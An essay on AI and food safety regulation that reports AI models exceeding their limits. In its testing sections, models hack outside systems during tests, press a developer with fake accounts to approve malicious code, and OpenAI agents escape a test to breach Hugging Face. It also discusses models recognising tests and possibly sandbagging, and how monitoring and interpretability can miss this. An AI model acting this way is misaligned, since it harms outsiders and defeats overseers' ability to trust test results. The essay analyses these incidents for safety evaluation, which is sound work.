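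The companies mostly define dangerous abilities against a fixed baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, in areas including chemical, biological and cyber weapons. For these levels, Google measures the help a model gives an attacker "relative to a baseline without generative AI", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. OpenAI's April 2025 framework measures how much a model helps novices make known biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021.

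Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach to new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

To judge the risk that AI might speed up its own development, Anthropic compares current progress with past progress. It would treat progress as dramatically faster if one year brought as much as two years used to and AI was a plausible cause. In the company's example, more computation and better methods together normally improve models by a factor of nine a year, so the threshold would be a factor of about 81 in one year. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that steady progress would not count, even if it stayed steady only because AI systems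 doing research made up for a slowdown elsewhere. That is sensible if the danger is the speed itself, but the company could then come to depend heavily on those systems without reaching the threshold.

Competitors matter more when a company decides what to do about a dangerous ability. Under one clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and establish that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

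The clause may not stay in the framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did, because a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and lose its ability to do safety research. Its policy now separates the measures it plans to take on its own from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. According to the document tracker ConductAtlas, Google similarly acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely.

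Anthropic has attached conditions to its use of marginal risk arguments. If the industry's overall risk is high and the company relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the release's benefits, and how it has pressed for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

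Some of Anthropic's commitments also become stricter depending on how it compares with its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures before going ahead.

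*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, cautiously approves of the change, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but the public is now less protected, because the old promise applied even when competitors behaved badly.

### A baseline that moves

Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills many people. Each new release raises that risk by 20%, and the developer compares it only with the release before. The chance rises to 1.2% with the first new release, 1.44% with the second and about 3% with the sixth. A developer with four releases a year would reach 3% in 18 months, and no reviewer would have seen an increase of more than 20% over the previous release.

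The drift is harder to notice when several companies take turns adding risk. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't prevent a rival from releasing a model, but the rival could have chosen not to release it. The rival can also treat Anthropic's last model as unavoidable. Each company can then truthfully say it added little risk, even if their combined risk triples.

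Chicken does not change in this way. Breeders have made the birds much larger since the 1950s, but the dangers of eating one are much the same. The FDA also compared Good Meat's cells with food made by other methods, not with Upside's newly reviewed cells.

US medical device regulation shows the risk of judging safety without a fixed comparator. The FDA clears most moderate-risk devices by finding them substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared the same way. DePuy used this route for a metal hip implant, then recalled it worldwide in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation.

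A new food mostly replaces the familiar one. Someone who eats a cultivated nugget for lunch will usually not eat an ordinary one as well, so if both are equally safe, the total risk stays about the same. But an attacker can try every available AI model. If two models each have a 10% chance of failing to stop a particular attacker, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 19%, so releasing a model exactly as safe as its rival could nearly double the risk.

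The marginal-risk argument is much more convincing when a competitor has already published an equally capable open-weight model with no effective safeguards. Attackers can download that model, so a regulator who blocked a better-protected one would stop almost none of them and would deprive hospitals and banks of a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems.

### When comparison is sound for models

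The comparison first needs a baseline from a fixed date. This is easier for models than for food, because a developer can store a 2023 model and run it unchanged on a test written in 2026. A baseline of people without AI is harder to preserve. A tester can give one group of biology students a model and another only a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a laboratory task. But students now have years of experience with AI, and search engines show AI-written answers, so the second group no longer cleanly represents people without AI. Results from earlier trials will become more valuable as AI's influence on such groups grows.

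The comparison also has to concern a named harm. A model described as "no more dangerous than the last model" could refuse more questions about explosives but be much better at breaking into computers. The FDA compared growth factors, nutrients and contaminants separately, and a good result on one did not offset a bad result on another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, used a similarly specific test. It concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical level for hacking because, given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The conclusion would have been the same if a rival had already released an equally skilled model.

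Hacking suits this method because an attack on a test system either works or fails, so testers can measure it. Biological weapons are harder to test because nobody can let novices make one, so testers have to use harmless substitutes. Google still labels its level for harmful manipulation as exploratory. The method is least reliable for sabotage by the model itself, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. Anthropic warns that future models may increasingly be able to do this. Two models could then get the same reassuring result for different reasons, so the comparison would mean very little.

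A comparison with a competitor's model also needs a judge who has examined both. OpenAI's clause lets OpenAI decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, although it probably knows much less about them than about its own. CAISI has tested models from several developers, so it is better placed to decide. Food firms have no such clause. If one firm sells contaminated chicken, it faces a recall, and its competitors must still meet the existing standard.

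If governments allow the marginal argument, they could require a developer to report both the model's risk against a fixed baseline and the risk it adds to what is already available. They could accept a competitor's release as a reason to release a similar model, but be much more reluctant to accept it as a reason for weaker safeguards. Any relaxation should also expire when the competitor repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, so that a temporary mistake doesn't set the standard permanently.

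## Looking for hazards that nobody has identified

A comparison with ordinary chicken would not reveal an unfamiliar toxin that the cells had begun to make, because no chemist would have thought to test for it. Each method of looking for such hazards misses some, so food regulators use several at once and estimate how much harm could still have gone undetected.

### Searching the production process

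The cheapest method is to search the production process for hazards step by step, which needs no laboratory. Upside did this for its own process, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) did it for cultivated meat in general. Their experts met in Singapore in November 2022 and published a list of hazards in 2023, arranged by four stages: obtaining the cells, growing them, harvesting them and processing the result into food. They found that many of the hazards also occur in ordinary food, and advised reviewers to concentrate on the ingredients and equipment specific to cell culture.

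British regulators require applicants to apply the same idea. Food Standards Scotland's *Supplementary guidance to applicants for the assessment of cell cultivated products*, which also covers applications to the FSA, requires a firm to explain how and why microbes could get in at each stage, where they might come from, and why each control is sufficient.

This kind of search can catch a hazard before anyone has a test for it, because it starts from causes. But people tend to find what experience has taught them to look for, and even a familiar process can produce something new, as happened in the 1989 poisonings from the food supplement L-tryptophan.

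Reviewers then look for a mechanism by which the possible hazard could harm someone who eats the food. The FDA did this for the inserted TERT gene and found no way for dead, cooked and digested cells to make a diner's own cells multiply. With a good argument that no mechanism exists, reviewers can rule out a harm without measuring anything.

Hazard identification fails when the science behind it is incomplete. In 1989 a British expert committee thought it most unlikely that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, would affect people, partly because scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, never had. In 1996 government scientists linked BSE to a fatal human brain disease. The probable cause is prions, misfolded proteins that ordinary cooking does not destroy. Food Standards Scotland now expects every applicant to discuss prions, even if only to explain why the risk is low.

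### Targeted and untargeted analysis

In a targeted analysis, a chemist measures a substance chosen in advance. Because the chemist can calibrate the instrument with a pure sample of it, the measured amount is reliable and the detection limit is known.

In an untargeted analysis, the chemist records as many substances as the instrument can detect and compares the pattern with that of a reference sample. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, may register thousands of signals in one piece of meat. The chemist may not be able to name most of them, but can try to identify one that is, say, ten times stronger in the harvested cells than in the starting cells. Similar methods exist for proteins (proteomics), small molecules (metabolomics) and the RNA copies that show which genes are active (transcriptomics).

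Untargeted methods produce many false alarms. If a chemist compares 5,000 signals and counts a difference as real when chance would produce it only 5% of the time, about 250 signals will look different even if the samples are the same. Real differences are common too, and most of them are harmless.

Singapore's rule for genetic drift, the changes that accumulate in a cell line as the cells divide, combines the two approaches. The Singapore Food Agency requires a firm to review the literature and either screen the genome against databases of toxins and allergens or compare the end-product cells with the starter cells. The firm then runs targeted tests for the substances identified.

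A genome screen can find a gene for a known allergen even if the cells are not using the gene. It cannot find a toxin that is missing from the databases, and it reveals little about how active a gene is. Comparing the end-product cells with the starter cells would reveal a large increase in a protein, whatever the reason. But it would miss a harmful substance that was already plentiful in the starter cells, and somebody still has to recognise the protein as undesirable before it goes on the list.

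The comparison is the better way to search for unknown hazards, but Singapore unfortunately lets firms choose the other option. British applicants have less room to avoid the comparison. Food Standards Scotland says firms may monitor drift mainly by comparing the culture with the starting material, for example in the cells' shape, growth and molecular markers. The agency also counts epigenetic drift, which a genome screen would not detect because gene activity changes while the DNA sequence stays the same.

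### What "not detected" settles

Suppose a laboratory tests meat for an impurity, using a method that can detect as little as 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, and finds none. Someone who eats 150 grams of the meat a day could still be taking in up to 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 milligrams, or 7.5 micrograms, of it daily.

If toxicologists have never studied the impurity, it has no official safe intake. Regulators then use the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake below which an untested substance of known chemical structure is unlikely to do harm. To set the thresholds for ordinary toxicity, toxicologists sorted about 600 chemicals that had been tested on animals into three classes by structure. For each class, they found the dose at which about 95% of the chemicals caused no visible harm and divided it by 100.

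Substances that may damage DNA need a much lower threshold, because even a tiny amount might slightly increase the risk of cancer. Toxicologists set this threshold so that the estimated lifetime cancer risk would be below about one in a million for most known carcinogens. The table shows EFSA's thresholds for a person who weighs 60 kilograms.

| Type of substance | Threshold, micrograms per kg of body weight a day | Threshold for a 60 kg adult, micrograms a day | Possible intake of 7.5 micrograms |
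|---|---|---|---|
| Class I, simple structures that suggest low toxicity | 30 | 1,800 | 240 times below |
| Class II, intermediate | 9 | 540 | 72 times below |
| Class III, structures that suggest higher toxicity | 1.5 | 90 | 12 times below |
| Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides | 0.3 | 18 | 2.4 times below |
| Substances that may damage DNA | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 50 times above |

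The laboratory's result is therefore reassuring about ordinary toxicity but nearly useless for judging the risk of DNA damage. The meat may still be safe, because the impurity may be absent. To settle the matter by measurement, the firm would need a method fifty times as sensitive, able to detect 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. It would often be easier to show that the impurity does not damage DNA.

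The thresholds help with untested substances but much less with unidentified ones, because a toxicologist has to know a substance's structure to choose the right threshold. EFSA also excludes some groups of substances from the method, including some of the most potent carcinogens. Singapore is more cautious and normally accepts the thresholds only as a way to decide what to test first.

Singapore arranges its tests in tiers, so that an applicant pays for expensive studies only if the results of cheaper ones justify them. The agency regards testing for DNA damage as the core of the assessment. Long-term cancer studies usually follow only if the DNA tests or the 90-day animal study produced a worrying result.

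### Feeding the whole food to rats

A feeding study with the whole food is an obvious way to look for unknown hazards, because the rats eat everything in the food, including substances that chemists haven't identified. EFSA often wants such a study when part of a novel food remains unidentified. South Korea requires a 90-day study for every novel food. Singapore, the United States, Israel, and Australia and New Zealand cleared cultivated meat without requiring animal tests of the whole food.

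*Scientific Opinion on Animal Toxicological Studies for the Safety Assessment* (2025) describes an unpublished study by a cultivated meat company that asked to remain anonymous. A laboratory gave rats up to 5 grams of cultivated cells per kilogram of body weight every day for 91 days, and the rats showed no ill effects. Dividing that dose by the customary factor of 100 gives a safe daily intake of 50 milligrams per kilogram, or about 3 grams for a 60-kilogram adult. The factor of 200 that EFSA normally applies to a 90-day study reduces this to 1.5 grams.

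Nobody believes that 4 grams of this meat is dangerous, but the study couldn't show that a normal portion is safe, because a rat can't eat enough meat. Very large amounts also make rats ill for reasons unrelated to contamination, such as too much protein.

The paper concludes that regulators should keep animal tests as a last resort, for example for a new ingredient of the growth medium that has no history of use, no toxicity data and a significant expected intake. It comes from a forum of companies, industry groups and regulators in the Asia-Pacific region, and some of its authors work for firms that help companies prepare safety assessments, so they have an interest in cheaper reviews. Their arithmetic is still correct, but their complaint about cost is weaker. A firm that runs 20,000-litre tanks can afford one study at about $213,000, though it might not be able to afford a new one after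 every small change to the medium.

The standard method also uses only 20 rats at each dose, so even if none of them falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 14%. Toxicologists normally make up for this by raising the dose until even a weak poison would make many animals ill, but they can't raise it far with a whole food.

### The missing long-term evidence

Critics of cultivated meat point out that nobody has studied people who have eaten it for many years. FoodNavigator lists limited long-term evidence among the main open questions. Jaydee Hanson of the Center for Food Safety, an American campaign group, told the site that safety depends largely on what a firm is growing. Responding to the general worry, Piotr Rzymski, a researcher at Poznan University of Medical Sciences, said research has not shown any harm to health.

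Hanson and Rzymski are both right, but a slow harm is hard to find even in a familiar food. In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency estimated that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. People had eaten sausages for centuries, but scientists had to study very large numbers of people over many years to measure this effect. If cultivated chicken had a similar effect, we could not detect it today.

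Approval can't wait for such evidence, because it can only come from people eating the food. The same gap existed for every other novel food that regulators have approved. The safety case for cultivated meat therefore rests mainly on its composition and the lack of any plausible mechanism for slow harm, and partly on how well regulators can detect harm after sale. This seems good enough for people who eat it occasionally, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that cultivated meat is healthier than ordinary meat.

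### Counting clean trials

Testers of AI models also have to interpret results in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails less often than about 3/*n*.

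After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people then use the model 100 million times, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. Testers would need about 300 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure in 100 million uses.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If a tester writes 50 scenarios and runs 200 small variations of each, the total is 10,000 trials, but the evidence about new situations is closer to that from 50 trials, for which the bound is 6%.

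Toxicologists look for hazards by raising the dose, and AI testers can do something similar by switching off a model's safeguards, giving it powerful tools and putting it in situations where bad behaviour would be useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the UK's AISI asked the company's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the safeguards off and the internet deliberately available. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

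AISI was testing hacking skill and had not set out to measure this hazard. A tester who recorded only whether the model found the data would have missed it. Too few runs could also have missed it. If the true rate was 9 in 43, or 21%, ten runs would not have shown it about one time in ten, and three runs about half the time.

Toxicologists can divide a rat's dose by 100 or 200 to get a cautious figure for people, but nobody has an equivalent number for AI. Reviewers therefore can't tell from the 21% how often the same model would behave this way with its safeguards on, doing office work for an ordinary customer.

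### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials resemble real use. Malicious users break this assumption because they choose their requests to make the model fail. If someone finds a method that works and posts it online, the failure rate among the people who copy it may be close to 100%, however many trials the developer ran without a failure.

For misuse, the effort and skill of the people who tried to break the safeguards are more informative than the number of trials. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also aimed to build an automated method at least as good at this as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing the automated system with programmes that had tested its safeguards against biological weapons over the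 previous months. Such attacks are a more realistic test than random questions. But Anthropic says it may in future face attackers, such as government-backed teams, who are more sophisticated than any it can simulate with paid outsiders.

### Models that recognise a test

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. In 2015, car regulators learned that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios are often tidier or more dramatic than ordinary work.

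By 2025 there was evidence that a model had scored well on safety tests partly because it recognised them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved unusually well in safety tests and sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to this suspicion. When they suppressed the patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

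The Mythos 5 case raises the same problem. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or a better ability to notice tests. More trials of the same kind would not settle the question, because the results would be clean under either explanation. Testers would have to change how real the situation seems to the model, or examine its internal workings.

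A model may behave better when it thinks it is in a test, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests that it can also behave worse. The post describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse. Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so reviewers can't correct for this by adding a safety margin in one direction.

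### A missing mechanism and a missing ability

Because clean behaviour is weak evidence, developers also rely on inability arguments, which hold that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. These resemble the FDA's arguments from missing mechanism, and for weak models they are just as convincing. A chatbot from 2020 could not have run a secret hacking campaign, whatever its aims.

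Several recent safety claims have relied on models' limited abilities. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because the models' abilities were limited (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the models Anthropic had in July 2026 for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training.

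The reviewers were otherwise harsh, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

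The FDA's reasoning about TERT will still be true in ten years because it depends on how digestion works. An argument that an AI model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability won't last as long, because developers spend billions of dollars making their models more capable. Each new model therefore needs a new argument, and the argument is weaker each time.

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability also gets weaker as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Early in 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research with catastrophic results. Many of the tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from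 automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic made the case again in August, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A test of ability also assumes that the model does its best. Unlike a chicken cell being tested for toxins, a model could deliberately perform badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists as a limitation that these abilities might be stronger than the company believes.

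Some missing-mechanism arguments about AI are valid. A model on a computer with no network connection can't break into a bank's computers, however clever it is. This argument still holds as the model improves, at least until the model can get around the barrier. But somebody has to check that the barrier works. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, everyone believed the models had no internet access, and a short program that tried to open a website would have shown that they had it.

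### Adding up weak evidence

Anthropic's August report is unusually explicit in trying to address a hazard nobody has seen. It argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that testers have missed. It gives four grounds for this, each resembling a method of food review.

| Anthropic's ground | Nearest method in food review |
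|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | History of safe use |
| Attempts to produce misalignment with deliberately bad training | A batch made under the worst plausible conditions |
| Examination of how the company trained these particular models | Step-by-step search of the production process |
| Tests of the finished models | Analysis of the final food |

Anthropic's confidence comes from combining these pieces of evidence, as in a food review, and it does not treat any one of them as conclusive. For example, it describes its evidence from deliberately bad training as making hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely". But weak pieces of evidence add up only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three arguments has a 30% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is under 3% if they are independent, but still 30% if one hidden fault would undermine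 them all.

Food reviewers can be fairly confident that their lines of evidence are independent, because a faulty lead test doesn't make a mistake in the genome screen more likely. Anthropic's grounds are more closely connected. If the company's tests can't detect a model that hides its aims, they could have missed the problem in earlier models too, and experience with those models would then be much weaker evidence. The examination of the training process is probably the most independent of the four, because it starts from what the company did rather than from how a model behaved.

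### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity rather than from what it writes. Their work is the nearest equivalent of untargeted analysis because they might notice something suspicious that no test was designed to provoke.

Some leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) explained that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on more immediate safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long hoped to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. The team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

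Lindsey's reasons also explain why reviewers need such tools. Testers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

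The most promising tools turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, and they help investigators work out why a model misbehaved. Explaining completely how a model works has proved much harder, and Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to serve as the main defence. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is a good example of what the tools can do now. The researchers already suspected that the model recognised tests, and they used its internal activity to check, so the experiment was closer to targeted analysis than to a search for unknown hazards.

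Chemists can also measure how much of a food remains unexplained. If its protein, fat, water and other components add up to 99% of its weight, at most 1% is unexplained, though that 1% could still contain a strong poison. Interpretability researchers have no comparable total, so when they find nothing alarming, they cannot say how much of the model remains unexamined.

### A drift rule for models

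Singapore's rule for genetic drift would transfer quite well to AI. A developer would first list the failures reported in similar models. It would then compare the new model with the one it was developed from, using safety tests, a large and varied set of ordinary tasks and, where the tools allow, measurements of internal activity. It would investigate any large, unexplained difference with a targeted test. The rule works for cells because the firm has kept a frozen stock of the starter cells, and developers can keep earlier versions of a model just as easily. If they train a new model from scratch, its predecessor is a poorer reference, and the comparison will produce more false alarms.

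Developers could also search the records of their own tests. Anthropic found three hacking incidents by examining about 141,000 transcripts, then learned that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Regulators would do well to require similar searches, but a Claude model may share blind spots with the models it reviews. An outside assessor could therefore read a random sample, including transcripts that the scan did not flag.

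Singapore's approach to undetected solvents would also work for failure rates. The developer would report the number of independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate, the expected number of uses, and any sign that the model had recognised the test. As with the impurity in the meat, the same result could be sufficient for one harm but not for another. A rate below 0.03% is good enough for wrong answers about train times, but not for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Nobody can run 300 million realistic trials of that, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a barrier that an outsider has checked.

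## Research, trial use and limits on approved uses

Some hazards appear only when people start to use a product, so regulators must decide how much use to allow before approval and which uses approval covers. Singapore does not restrict research on novel foods, permits small tastings before approval, and limits an approved food to the uses its maker declared. AI developers also release models in stages, but a model can do harm before its first release.

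### Research and tastings in Singapore

A firm can develop a novel food without the SFA's permission, provided it doesn't sell the result. The agency can safely allow this because cells in a laboratory don't harm anyone unless they are eaten.

The Singapore Food Agency may take action against a firm that serves an unassessed novel food at a tasting to promote its business. The firm can apply for an exemption, but only after it has submitted its dossier and the agency has checked that it contains enough information to evaluate. The firm must apply ten weeks before the event.

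The firm may invite at most 30 people, whom it names to the agency in advance. They confirm in writing that they are volunteers, that they know the food is unapproved, and that they can withdraw at any time. The firm must also prepare for allergic reactions and report any adverse events that occur within two weeks.

The firm has to prove less than it would for approval. It must assess the acute risks from microbes, contaminants, toxins and allergens to show that eating the food once will not make anyone ill, but it does not yet have to establish the effects of eating it for years.

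A tasting mainly shows whether people like the food. The SFA expects firms to use tastings for product development and to impress clients and investors. Tastings are weak safety tests. If one person in 100 would react badly to a food, there is about a 74% chance that a group of 30 would include no such person. The SFA does use the results to catch obvious problems. A firm needs a new exemption for every event, even with the same batch of food, and must show that the last event caused no adverse reactions.

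### Staged release of AI models

The nearest AI equivalent of a tasting is a restricted release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, which would use the model for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to search for flaws. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days what it had learned.

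By early June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws was now the slowest part of the work. It then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

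Under the US order of June 2026, the government's early access comes before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, according to Taft.

| Stage | Who takes part | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore tasting | Up to 30 named volunteers | Flavour and common acute reactions | Rare reactions and slow harm |
| Government access under the US order | Officials, for up to 30 days | Dangerous hacking ability | Other dangers, and problems in ordinary use |
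| Restricted release to partners | Selected organisations | Flaws in the partners' software, and how fast they can repair them | What a malicious user would try |
| General release with safeguards | Anyone | Ways around the safeguards, and unforeseen uses | Little, but the public is already exposed |

Some of the tasting rules work badly for AI. Tasters consent to a risk that falls almost entirely on themselves. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview from a partner, the victims would have been strangers who had not consented, so Anthropic's security requirements mattered much more than the partners' consent. Capping the number of participants also protects less, because fifty organisations can run a model millions of times, far more than the thirty portions that thirty tasters eat.

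The rule that each tasting needs a new exemption would transfer better. Anthropic consulted its partners and the US government before it widened access, but it made the decision itself. A regulator could require the developer to report incidents from one stage before starting the next, including attempted thefts and any case in which the model exceeded its instructions. The reporting period would have to be longer than two weeks, because a company may not notice a break-in for months.

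The last step, from partners to the public, is the hardest. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. On 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that requests on some topics go to a weaker model instead, and that the company deliberately made the safeguards too broad, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic probably decided that accepting less precise safeguards would let it release the model sooner.

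The jailbreak claim that led to Fable's shutdown came after this release. The partner stage was unlikely to give warning of it, because trusted partners had no reason to attack the safeguards Fable would depend on. A trial with hostile testers would be more informative at that point than a larger trial with friendly ones.

### Conditions on approved uses

Approval in Singapore covers only the food categories the firm has named, at the levels it has proposed. In an example from the Singapore Food Agency, an ingredient makes up as much as 10% of some breads and 7% of cakes, cookies and pies. A firm that wanted to add it to breakfast cereal would need fresh approval, because people would then eat more of it in total. The agency treats the choice between selling through restaurants or supermarkets as a commercial decision for the firm.

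These conditions bind the seller, while consumers are limited by how much they can eat. If reviewers assume that people eat 150 grams a day, someone who eats 600 grams gets four times the expected dose. The usual safety factor of 100 or 200 easily covers that, and hardly anyone could eat a hundred times the expected portion.

AI use has no such ceiling. One customer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, unless the price or the developer's limits prevent it, and the price is falling quickly. Anthropic charged partners $125 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) for Mythos Preview, and it charges $40 for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November.

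A list of permitted uses would also defeat the purpose of a general model, since customers buy one partly for uses the developer never thought of. Fable's safeguards instead allow everything except certain blocked topics, which is the only workable default for a model that anyone can use.

Mythos is closer to the food approach, in which one ingredient can have different limits in bread and cake. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations that need Mythos for defensive security or biomedical research must apply for it, and since October the security programme has had three tiers of access. One model can therefore have different conditions for different users.

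Limits on approved uses are hard to enforce because a developer can't see a customer's purpose. A hospital's security team and a criminal who has stolen the team's password could type the same request. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* surveys five kinds of safeguard. Only two of them, monitoring and access control, mainly work on people as they use the model. Developers apply the other three before release, by filtering the training data, training the model further and testing it.

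Regulators should base conditions on what the developer controls and an inspector can check. They could specify which users must prove their identity, which topics the model must refuse, and how long it may work without supervision. Simply forbidding harmful use would add little. Limits on the amount of use would work better against hacking than against weapons development. An attacker who wants to scan 100,000 companies needs many runs, which the developer can notice, while somebody stuck on one step in making a nerve agent may need only one answer. None of these conditions would restrict the use of a model whose weights anyone can download.

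### Harm during development

A research exemption like the one for food would be unsafe for AI models, which have already caused harm during development and testing. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to escape the limits of a test, and hacked Hugging Face. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

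Three days later the minister for AI told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had all disclosed incidents over the summer in which agents did things their operators had not intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In each case the operators had set a task and then left the agent alone for hours or days. AISI's inclusion is awkward because it means that a safety test can itself harm outsiders, whereas a trial that feeds cultivated meat to rats puts only the rats at risk.

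The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in British law, and lists weak controls on internal deployment separately from the lack of safety evidence before release. The distinction matters because a law that required only evidence before release would still let a developer run a dangerous model on its own systems for months while it prepared the evidence.

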